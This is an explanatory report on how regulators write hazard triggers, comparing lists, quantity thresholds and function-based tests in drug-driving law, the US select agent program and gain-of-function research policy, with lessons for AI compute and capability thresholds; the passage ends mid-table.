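# List-based and function-based hazard triggers in biosecurity, chemical and financial regulation, and their lessons for AI thresholds

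## What a regulatory trigger does, and the ways to write one

A regulatory trigger is the condition that decides whether a legal duty applies. In the United States, a laboratory that stores the anthrax bacterium must register with the federal government. A chemical warehouse must meet extra safety duties once it holds enough of certain dangerous substances, and a bank must meet extra capital requirements once it grows large enough. Legislators and regulators write these conditions in advance to identify the cases that deserve closer attention, but the conditions rarely match the danger exactly.

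Regulators have written triggers differently in three long-running regimes. The United States Federal Select Agent Program guards against the theft, loss and accidental release of pathogens and toxins that could do grave harm to people, animals or crops. Laboratories must register and accept inspection if they possess, use or transfer a select agent, which is a pathogen or toxin on the program's official list.

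The European Union's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, guard against fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial sites. They apply once a site's stock of dangerous substances reaches set tonnages.

Rules for systemically important banks and other financial firms guard against a collapse that spreads from one firm to its creditors and trading partners, and then to the wider economy. Regulators identify these firms by size and other signs of how much damage their failure would do, and supervise them more strictly.

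### Why regulators draw a line at all

Scrutiny costs money for both regulators and the organisations they regulate. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes what a select agent registration involves. The FBI runs background checks, federal inspectors visit before work starts, and the laboratory must have plans for security, protecting its staff from infection and responding to incidents. Registration must be renewed every three years, with another inspection. About 300 organisations were registered in 2016. Extending the same treatment to every school, clinic and brewery that handles microbes would overwhelm the inspectors and add almost no safety, since nearly all of those microbes are harmless.

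Governments reason in a similar way about small firms. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2017) observes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that governments throughout the world exempt or favour these firms, and often justify this by economies of scale in compliance. A written safety plan, for example, may cost a workshop of ten people nearly as much as it costs a factory of a thousand.

### Lists, quantities and functions

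British driving law contains every main type of trigger. A list-based trigger is met when an item appears by name on an official list. For example, under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, a substance is a controlled drug if a schedule to the Act lists it or ministers have put it under a temporary order. A substance covered by neither is not controlled, even if it is equally intoxicating. Checking a substance's status takes a minute and requires no expertise in pharmacology.

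A quantity threshold is met when a measured amount reaches a set figure. A familiar example is the drink-drive limit, which is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in England and Wales. Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 in December 2014. A driver over the limit commits the offence however well they drive. Blood alcohol is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the hazard, and tightening a limit on a proxy need not reduce the hazard. James and Francesconi report in *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders* that Scotland's lower limit did not lead to fewer road accidents, and they stress enforcement and measures aimed at high-risk drivers. Ministers have nonetheless consulted on lowering the limit in England and Wales, as they told the UK Parliament (2026) in June.

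A function-based trigger applies to a thing because of what it does or could do, whatever its name or size. Driving while unfit through drugs is an offence of this type, whichever drug the driver took. According to the British government's guidance page *Drugs and driving*, police check for the effect directly with a roadside assessment, which may include asking the driver to walk in a straight line.

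Real systems mix these forms. In 2013 Parliament added an offence (section 5A) that combines a list with quantities. It bans driving with a specified controlled drug in the blood above the limit for that drug. Scotland's limits per litre of blood are 10 micrograms for cocaine, 20 for ketamine and 550 for diazepam, a sedative. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the driver was impaired.

Parliament still kept the older impairment offence. According to the official notes to the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, police would need it for drivers impaired by drugs that no regulation specifies, including "legal highs", and for patients who drove badly after taking a listed drug on medical advice, which is a defence to the new offence. The notes also say that ministers may set a limit from evidence of road risk, or treat any appreciable amount of a drug as unacceptable. Two limits in the same table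 may therefore differ in how closely they track danger.

AI rules use the same kinds of trigger under other names. A compute threshold is a quantity threshold that counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A capability threshold is a function-based trigger, which a model meets when tests show that it can do a specified dangerous thing.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats every rule as a generalisation that will give the wrong result in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows some seventeen-year-olds who do not. On Schauer's account, officials who set a rule aside whenever it gives the wrong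 answer are treating it as a rule of thumb and deciding each case on its merits.

An official can often correct a rule that covers too much more easily than one that covers too little. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. A doorman who lets in a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who stretches the sign to cover bears and pigs. A legislature's silence can also count as a decision to leave something out. Schauer warns that this contrast depends on a view about which misuse of official power is worse. In safety regulation, an agency can often fix over-inclusion by granting an exemption, but a hazard missing from a list may stay outside the law until someone amends the list.

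A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff between list-based and functional triggers. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 research projects, of which 10 are dangerous. An official list of organisms would cover 10 projects, 6 of them dangerous. A functional test based on what the work might produce would cover 110 projects, including 9 of the dangerous ones.

| Trigger (invented figures) | Projects flagged | Dangerous projects caught | Missed cases | False alarms |
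|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 10 | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Functional test | 110 | 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 110 − 9 = 101 |

Under the list, 60% of the files that reviewers open concern a dangerous project, compared with about 8% under the functional test. The list also sorts more projects correctly, 992 against 898, but this doesn't show that it is the better trigger, because a regulator who flagged nothing would sort 990 correctly and miss every danger. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the list to the test adds 100 reviews and catches 3 more dangerous projects, or about 33 extra reviews for each one. Those reviews are well worth doing if a missed project could start an epidemic, but they are a poor use of inspectors if the worst outcome is a contaminated bench.

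The table leaves out the work of applying the functional test. Someone has to judge each of the 1,000 projects to find the 110 that meet it, whereas a clerk can compare names with a list.

Using both triggers together looks attractive on these figures. A regulator who reviews every project that meets either trigger opens between 110 and 115 files, because the list adds at most four false alarms and the one dangerous project that the test missed. If the list includes that project, the regulator finds all ten dangerous projects.

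### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a closely related choice, between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as an instruction to drive safely, a court or official decides afterwards what it required. Rules tend to take more work to write, because someone must investigate and decide in advance, but less work to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the official who judges what they did.

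A little algebra shows when each is cheaper. Let writing the rule cost R and writing the standard S, with R larger, and let each use cost r under the rule and s under the standard, with s larger. Over n uses the rule is cheaper when

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard and saves $1,000 each time it is used, it pays for itself after 1,000 uses. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and uniform. Standards suit conduct that is rare, or that varies so much that the drafters of a rule would have to study many situations that may never arise.

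Besides comparing costs, Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A standard that nobody can interpret beforehand gives them less guidance, even if a court later applies it wisely.

Lists and quantity thresholds are plainly rules in this sense. Function-based triggers are harder to classify. "Unfit to drive" is close to a standard, but a regulator could also write a functional trigger as a detailed test, with the procedure and pass mark fixed in advance, which would make it a rule. Kaplow argues for separating the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when it gets its content. Much of the complaint that rules fit badly is about simple rules, and a detailed rule can fit the hazard better than a crude standard does.

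Waiting until work is finished to judge its risk is a poor option for hazards such as an escaped pathogen. Regulators have to predict the risk beforehand, and predictions about unfamiliar work take a lot of effort and are open to dispute. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that even experts will disagree about the risk of a pathogen that someone could engineer but that does not yet exist. They credit checklists with being clear and requiring less expertise from government inspectors. They find the evidence ambiguous on whether checklists are harder to game, because clear requirements leave a laboratory less vagueness to exploit but also let it know what inspectors will look for.

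### Novel and diffuse hazards

A trigger that worked well when it was written can fail against a novel hazard, meaning one that did not exist or that nobody recognised at the time. Schauer accepts that even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may go wrong in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined, a possibility that philosophers of law call open texture. Lists are the most exposed because a new hazard has no entry. "Legal highs" are a familiar example, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that the select agent list has the same weakness for engineered pathogens.

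A function-based trigger handles this case better than a list. The impairment offence covers a drug invented last week because the drug makes people drive badly, as older drugs do. But if the drug caused harm in a way the offence does not describe, the trigger would not cover it, just as the list did not.

A diffuse hazard arises from many sources, none of which crosses the threshold alone. Quantity thresholds are the triggers most likely to miss such a hazard, and they can make it worse. Kaplow gathers evidence on both points. Small Chinese manufacturers that had faced lighter regulation contributed heavily to water pollution, and in the United States production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and air quality suffered somewhat. Firms also change their size to stay under a threshold. Some American companies remained small to avoid stricter securities reporting,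 and French labour rules that begin at fifty employees have distorted firm sizes. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, a study of California's carbon market, finds that firms there also cluster near the emissions threshold.

Kaplow's model shows why such clustering is harder to judge than it looks. In the model, regulation applies only to firms whose output exceeds a threshold, and it reduces but does not eliminate the harm from each unit of output. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and accept regulation. Moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the threshold, and the rest would produce less than that anyway.

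In an invented example, a regulated firm makes 100 tonnes of a product and does one unit of harm per tonne. Each unregulated tonne does two units of harm. If the firm cuts output to 40 tonnes to escape regulation, total harm falls from 100 to 80. If it cuts output only to 60 tonnes, harm rises to 120. Society also loses the value of the missing output and saves the cost of compliance, so the net effect can be good or bad. Contrary to the usual defence of exemptions, Kaplow finds that the best exemption may be none at all, even where compliance is very expensive. This result is theoretical and depends on how much harm small producers do and how firms respond.

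A function-based trigger does not by itself catch diffuse hazards, because an inspector who examines small sources one at a time will correctly find that each does little harm. To cover their combined harm, regulators have to add the sources together, lower the threshold enough to include the small ones, or impose the duty on everyone who engages in a given practice.

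## The select agent list: regulating pathogens by name

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory's duties depend on whether a microbe's name is on the list, even if an unlisted microbe is just as dangerous.

### How an agent gets onto the list

Congress set up the program in two steps. In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, it told the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous agents. The department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded with a list of 46 agents and toxins. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended regulation to anyone who possesses or uses a listed agent.

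*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), published in the Federal Register, restates CDC's criteria for listing an agent. The health secretary must consider how the agent affects human health, how contagious it is and by what route, and whether effective drugs and vaccines are available. The secretary may add any other appropriate criterion, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. In practice, CDC considers a longer set of factors, such as the fatality rate, how long the agent survives in the air, and how easily someone could produce it or alter its genes.

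The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lists threats to livestock and crops and shares responsibility with CDC for agents that threaten both people and animals. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) includes a criterion, added by Congress in 2018, that requires officials to consider whether listing an agent would seriously harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it.

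These criteria all concern what a pathogen does or what listing it would do. Officials therefore apply something close to a functional test, but only when they decide whether to list an agent. After that, a laboratory just checks the agent's name against the list, which is only as current as the officials' last review.

A laboratory registers for particular agents and must amend its registration before working with another. Inspectors also return between renewals, often unannounced. If they find serious or repeated failures, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives the laboratory 30 days to fix them or lets it follow an agreed plan. The program can also immediately suspend work with a given agent, by a given researcher or in a given room. It issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025.

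### Tier 1 and the exclusions

By 2008 the list had grown to 79 entries, according to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study by Georgetown University researchers. A 2010 presidential order called for a shorter list and stricter treatment of the worst agents. A 2012 revision then cut the list to 66 and put 13 of them in a new category, Tier 1. This category covers agents that present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Officials have since added two more agents to the tier. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess staff members' suitability before giving them access, install extra barriers and intrusion detection, and brief staff every year on insider threats.

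*Trimming tiers* compared the 15 Tier 1 agents with the rest of the list. Without treatment, Tier 1 agents kill an average of 48% of those infected, against 24% for the others. About 80% of Tier 1 agents have a history of weapons research or attempted acquisition, compared with 52% of the others. But the share that can pass from one host to another is similar, at 53% for Tier 1 and 56% for the rest. Fifteen agents is a small sample, and much of the weapons history rests on anecdote. Still, the pattern suggests Tier 1 reflects fears of a deliberate attack more than pandemic potential, which fits the wording of the 2010 order.

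The program also excludes some less dangerous versions of listed agents. One is the Sterne strain of the anthrax bacterium, a weakened form that vets use to vaccinate livestock. If a researcher restores an excluded strain's virulence, the select agent rules apply again. Since 2012, CDC has excluded the milder of the two main branches, or clades, of monkeypox virus.

Toxins are excluded from the rules up to a set quantity. CDC recently raised that limit for certain conotoxins, a type of paralysing poison, from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed various toxins, and CDC found that the lethal doses of conotoxins were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits.

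### One revision from start to finish

The conotoxin change was part of a revision that CDC and APHIS opened in March 2020 and that took effect almost five years later.

| Date | Step | Months after first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | CDC and APHIS ask for comments on possible changes | 0 |
| 12 June to 11 December 2020 | Committee of government experts meets seven times | 3 to 9 |
| 30 January 2024 | Agencies publish proposed rules | 46 |
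| 17 December 2024 | Agencies publish final rules | 57 |
| 16 January 2025 | Changes take effect | 58 |

The 2002 Act requires both departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years. This revision took 58 months, not counting any work before the first notice, which is 34 months longer than a full cycle. The longest gap, more than three years, was between the committee's last meeting and the proposed rules. The pandemic may explain part of that gap. The agencies had also combined the list changes with unrelated changes to laboratory procedures, and they separated the two at the end to avoid delaying the list further.

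APHIS wrote that the review "was initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". If starting a review on time is enough to meet the requirement, the two-year cycle doesn't limit how long an outdated entry can stay on the list.

The agencies removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. CDC reasoned that the disease they cause kills few patients, rarely spreads from person to person and responds to treatment. Of the 335 comments that CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two supported keeping them. Researchers and livestock groups complained that the rules were delaying vaccines for wild animals and better tests for farm animals, and APHIS agreed that the rules burdened research. CDC and APHIS still recommend the same high-containment laboratories for work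 with *Brucella*.

The fourth was *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a crop pathogen that one commenter described as difficult to grow. The fifth, African horse sickness virus, was more contentious. An opponent of its removal pointed out that the disease kills a large share of infected horses, that insects able to carry it already live in the United States and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS accepted that the disease was deadly but removed the virus because an attacker would struggle to spread a virus that depends on insects, and because vaccines exist abroad. The decision depended on a judgement about attackers as well as on the biology of the virus.

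CDC also abandoned two of its own proposals for practical reasons. One would have removed the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, the stricter category, while leaving the toxin in. CDC still believed that the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them there because commenters persuaded it that laboratories would struggle to apply different rules to an organism and its toxin.

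The second proposal was to list only the more dangerous clade of monkeypox virus by name. Tests in common use during the 2022 outbreak could not tell the clades apart. CDC kept the broader name, so a sample counts as a select agent until someone shows that it belongs to the excluded clade. A list is easy to apply only if laboratories can tell which name applies to their sample.

CDC tightened controls on Nipah virus, which kills an estimated 40% to 100% of those infected, by moving it into Tier 1. Nine of the ten people who commented opposed the move, but every laboratory registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and had the extra security in place.

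The list has changed little since. As of May 2026, the Federal Select Agent Program's latest announcement of changes was still *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), and a program fact sheet gave a total of 63 agents and toxins. The next revision is due in December 2026, counting two years from the final rules.

### What the program has prevented, and what it costs

The main evidence that the program works is its enforcement record. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that it had suspended or revoked about 10 organisations' permission to work with select agents by 2016, when about 300 were registered. By late 2021 it had also stopped about 10 restricted experiments, which need special approval because they could make a listed agent more dangerous, for instance by making it resistant to drugs. The three former CDC officials they interviewed considered registration very effective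 and said that some laboratories never get through it. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

This is reasonable evidence that the program catches bad practice that would otherwise have continued, but it doesn't show how much safer anyone is. The suspensions cover more than a decade and the 300 covers one year, so dividing one by the other does not give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many of the blocked experiments would have gone wrong. *Trimming tiers* notes that the government has no mechanism for measuring whether the rules reduce risk. Former officials are not neutral judges of their old program. The Scientist reported that a year-long investigation by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found safety lapses in approved laboratories and a lack of independent oversight.

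The costs fall mostly on newcomers. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) estimated that a medium-sized research institute would spend about $79,000 in its first year to register, with a range from $41,000 to $937,000. A registered institute would spend about $67 in staff time to add another agent. These figures are rough because CDC took the registration cost from a 2005 analysis and adjusted it for inflation. But the gap is so large that a scientist with a passing interest in a listed pathogen has a strong reason to study something else.

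*Trimming tiers* argues that listing an agent discourages research, which leaves officials with little new data for reconsidering the listing, so the agent stays listed. The *Brucella* case fits this argument well, but the study's own figures complicate it. Developers have taken vaccines through mid-stage trials or to a foreign licence for 73% of Tier 1 agents but only 38% of the others, so the agents under the strictest rules have seen the most progress. The study attributes this to governments spending more on the pathogens they fear most, which seems right. Funding can evidently offset the regulatory burden in some cases, and research is most likely to suffer on agents that are listed but poorly funded. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found only limited and mixed evidence that the rules have held back defences against biological attack.

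### A proposed way off the list

The government has published criteria for adding agents but, according to *Trimming tiers*, none specifically for removing them or taking them out of Tier 1. The study contrasts this with the endangered species list, where officials use the same criteria to add and remove species and treat removal as a goal.

It proposes setting thresholds on the data sheets that the program already keeps for each agent. A threshold could be a fixed level, such as the lower half of the scale for a given risk, or an improvement of two levels from the current score. Officials would consider taking an agent out of Tier 1 once it met at least one threshold, and removing it from the list once it met at least three. A new vaccine would count because it reduces the danger, and better knowledge could count too. For example, experts can only estimate the infectious dose of most Tier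 1 agents, and the case for strict control would weaken if research showed that the true dose was higher than estimated.

The government would fund experiments to fill these gaps. Where possible, the experiments would use mice with human-like immune systems and harmless relatives of the listed agents, because research that reveals how a pathogen causes harm can also help someone misuse it.

Published thresholds would make removals faster and easier to contest. But counting how many thresholds an agent meets is a crude way to combine the evidence, because an agent could meet three minor ones and still be extremely lethal and contagious. Officials would need to weight the criteria or make some compulsory. The study leaves open whether an agent must meet all its thresholds or only some. The thresholds also would not address dangerous agents that are missing from the list.

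### New viruses and old names

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread through about thirty countries in 2003. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV, was added to the select agent list in October 2012, according to the reference article *Select Agent Program*. For nine years, the main federal law on dangerous pathogens did not cover a virus that had already caused an international emergency.

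SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has never been on the list, although CDC had counted at least 723,205 American deaths from it by October 2021. There is a reasonable case for leaving it off. The virus was already widespread, so securing laboratory samples would have done little to protect the public, while listing it would have required every laboratory working on vaccines or treatments to register.

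In November 2021 CDC listed "chimeric" viruses, which are hybrids made by deliberately inserting genetic material for SARS-CoV virulence factors into SARS-CoV-2. A virulence factor is a gene or genetic change that helps a pathogen infect, spread or cause disease. CDC worried that a researcher could create a virus that spreads like SARS-CoV-2 and is as deadly as SARS-CoV.

The existing entry for SARS-CoV did not cover such an experiment. As CDC explained in the Federal Register (2023), the rules applied to genetic material only if it could produce an infectious listed virus, which generally takes most of the genome. A single SARS-CoV gene was therefore unregulated, as was the virus that would receive it, even though combining them could produce something more dangerous than either.

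CDC acted quickly once it had identified the problem, making the listing effective on the day of publication and taking comments afterwards, as it had done for the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Laboratories had a month to declare any chimeric viruses they held and three months to register, and they needed CDC's approval before making new ones. So officials can change the list in a day when they see an urgent threat, while removing *Brucella* by the ordinary route took almost five years.

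The new entry is partly function-based. It names two parent viruses and a way of combining them, but it also depends on what the inserted genes do. Two commenters asked CDC to define its terms, and CDC supplied a definition of virulence factors and a guidance document with examples. Function-based triggers tend to require this sort of extra work.

By September 2022 no laboratory had applied to work with the chimeras. Perhaps nobody wanted to make them, or perhaps the rules deterred laboratories, which would be consistent with one academic's earlier warning to CDC that the listing would slow useful science.

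### Pathogens that do not exist yet

CDC could list the SARS chimeras before anyone was known to have made one because it had thought of that combination. The entry would not cover a chimera made from unlisted relatives of both parent viruses. The list's main gap is that genetic engineering allows far more combinations than officials could ever write down, and nobody can be sure which would be dangerous without making them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider engineered pathogens the greatest source of catastrophic biological risk.

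Broader names help a little. In the 2024 revision, CDC replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus*, so the list will automatically cover any species that taxonomists later assign to the genus. CDC declined one commenter's request to also include any natural or artificial strain similar enough to the genus. Another commenter asked CDC to oversee genetic material that someone could use to build a listed agent. CDC acknowledged that building one was getting easier, but promised only to review the risk further.

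The list can also omit pathogens that scientists know well. A commenter asked why it did not include H2N2, the influenza subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic. CDC replied that it weighs additions against its criteria and would keep assessing the list, but it did not add H2N2.

In the same consultation, CDC received a more basic complaint that a list could no longer deal with unknown and engineered threats and that the agency should regulate by risk. CDC answered that the statute requires it to maintain a list. It offered to consider more tiers at the next review, but these would only sort the listed agents more finely and would still leave out unlisted ones. Congress would probably have to change the statute before CDC could replace the list.

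To explore alternatives, the program commissioned Sandia National Laboratories' *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, a review of risk-based oversight that drew on industries such as aviation and offshore drilling. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that proposals to base the program more on risk had not taken effect, for reasons that remain unclear. They suggest that CDC may lack inspectors qualified to assess such risks, or may fear liability for a wrong assessment. *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a report by Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025) for the research organisation RAND, surveys the program's gaps in light of emerging biotechnologies and suggests ways to reduce them.

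Other American rules cover only some of the work that the select agent list leaves out. Federal policies on risky pathogen research applied only to institutions with federal funding when Anderson-Samways and Acharya reviewed them in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent program. A privately funded laboratory that engineered an unlisted pathogen could therefore fall outside both the research policies and the select agent program. Canada requires a licence for work on engineered pathogens as well as listed ones. The American research policy of July 2026 defines dangerous research by its outcome.

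## Defining dangerous pathogen research by its outcome

For two decades, American officials and their advisers have tried to cover engineered pathogens by describing the experiments that might create them. The resulting policies attach conditions to federal research money.

### A listed agent and a listed experiment

The 2004 Fink Report, by a National Research Council committee under the biologist Gerald Fink, listed seven types of experiment that should be reviewed beforehand. They included making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, and making it more virulent or more transmissible. The report defined the seven types by what an experiment would do rather than by the microbe involved.

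The United States still had no general policy on such work in late 2011, when its biosecurity advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The papers described altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. The board first asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, and later reversed its advice (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

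In March 2012, the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause harm. The policy applied to projects that involved at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and that researchers expected to produce at least one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Reviewers then decided whether each project was of concern and, if so, weighed its risks and benefits. A companion policy in 2014 set out the duties of research institutions.

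This trigger would have caught the ferret experiments, because H5N1 was on the list. But *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 15 entries were also select agents. The policy therefore added questions about experiments but no new microbes. It did not cover a project to make an unlisted animal virus spread between people.

Officials soon had to add other viruses to their rules by name. The health department published a stricter framework for H5N1 research in February 2013, just before China reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9. In April the health secretary declared that H7N9 could cause a public health emergency, and in August the department extended the framework to cover it. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments and again named the viruses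 covered: influenza, SARS and MERS.

### Judging the pathogen that comes out

In 2016, the advisory board proposed a trigger for research that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen that was likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Epstein calls this the first American trigger for such research to be based on risk instead of a list. It also depended on the resulting pathogen, so a team that started with a harmless-looking animal virus could still need approval.

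Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it, and that the experiment would be unnecessary if they could. Epstein replies that any review before an experiment has to rely on prediction. That is true, but it doesn't show how accurate those predictions can be.

The White House adopted the board's test in January 2017 for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and the health department put it into practice that December. Projects that met the test went to reviewers above the funding agency. Approval required, among other conditions, that the new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this condition the most important safeguard. Without it, a laboratory could create a threat that would not otherwise have existed and justify the work as preparation for that threat.

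The department reviewed only four projects under this framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Several respondents may work at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, most of this research escaped review. Either way, the people responsible for applying the trigger did not agree on what it covered.

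The same disagreement became public over coronavirus research that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of its parent. This requirement added a quantity threshold to a function-based judgement.

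At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. According to Epstein, they disagreed because Paul used the phrase to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that met the federal trigger. NIH has said that the Wuhan project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19, whose origin remains unsettled.

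### A wider policy that never took effect

In May 2024, the White House merged the earlier policies into one with two categories. The first still combined listed agents with listed effects, but expanded the lists from 15 agents to more than 100 and from seven effects to nine. The second covered pathogens with pandemic potential, regardless of which microbe the researchers started with. It required only "moderate to severe" disease, a lower threshold than before, because COVID-19 had shown that a virus could devastate the world while killing a modest share of those infected. The policy also removed exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

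The drafters tried to settle the argument about prediction by defining "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met the definition if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts did not have to be confident it would happen, but an outcome that was technically possible and highly unlikely did not count.

Epstein found gaps even in this wider test. It referred to modifying "any pathogen", so it could miss experiments that make a harmless microbe dangerous, which the Fink Report had included. The test also dropped the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of federal oversight, still gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific than its predecessors.

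President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, so laboratories never had to follow it. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. According to Reason (2025), critics had long complained that those policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

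The order also halted work. Under NIH's terms from June 2025, reproduced on a University of Maine compliance page, NIH would terminate projects that met the order's definition if foreign organisations ran them in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. It would suspend other projects that met the definition until a new policy was in force. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

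### Taking the 2026 definition apart

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. That is accurate when compared with the 2012 and 2014 policies, but the government had used a functional trigger for pandemic pathogens since 2017. The bigger change is that federal agencies may no longer fund a project that meets the trigger, whereas reviewers could approve one under the earlier policies. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the new rule the first explicit prohibition.

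A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets three conditions. First, it must involve a biological agent, defined as any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage materials or natural resources. This condition excludes very little, since even a mould that spoils bread would qualify.

Second, the research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

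1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting helpful immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, with one change that matters for vaccine research. The 2012 wording made an exception for work that disrupted immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification, and the new wording omits that exception. A footnote partly restores it by having reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against its possible harm.

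Another footnote places "mirror organisms" under the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. Naming them settles whether the general wording covers them, which a reader could reasonably doubt because there is no natural mirror microbe to make more harmful. The policy's rules on foreign research also rely on a list of countries, institutions and individuals of concern, which officials must review every year.

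None of the seven outcomes requires a minimum size of change, so making a microbe survive slightly longer on a bench would count as increasing its stability. The third condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", therefore has to separate the dangerous projects from the rest.

The policy defines significant consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and lost trade in an important farm commodity. Several smaller effects can count together, and the harm may come from published information as well as from an escaped microbe. But the definition gives no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses, and explaining "significant" as "substantially negative" doesn't help a researcher judge a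 borderline project.

This condition also gives university biosafety committees an unfamiliar job. They normally assess whether a laboratory can contain a microbe. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) argues that committees applying the similar test in the executive order must assume that containment may fail, and then ask whether the consequences would be acceptable given the expected benefits. On that reading, a laboratory's good safety record does not exempt its research from the trigger.

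### Prohibited research and "potential" research

A project that only "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, and could have significant consequences, falls into a separate category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies can fund after an outside review.

The boundary depends on how likely the outcome is. The policy reuses the 2024 wording to explain that research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define the "substantial risk" that makes a project ineligible. If experts put the chance of an unwanted outcome at 5%, one agency could send the proposal to review while another rejected it. A researcher who deliberately seeks the outcome crosses this boundary at any probability if the consequences could be significant.

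Two hypothetical projects show how the triggers sort research differently. In the first, a team alters an unlisted animal virus so that it can infect a new host. In the second, a team studies how a common fungus becomes resistant to a medicine and produces resistant samples in the process.

| Trigger | Virus with a new host | Fungus with drug resistance |
|---|---|---|
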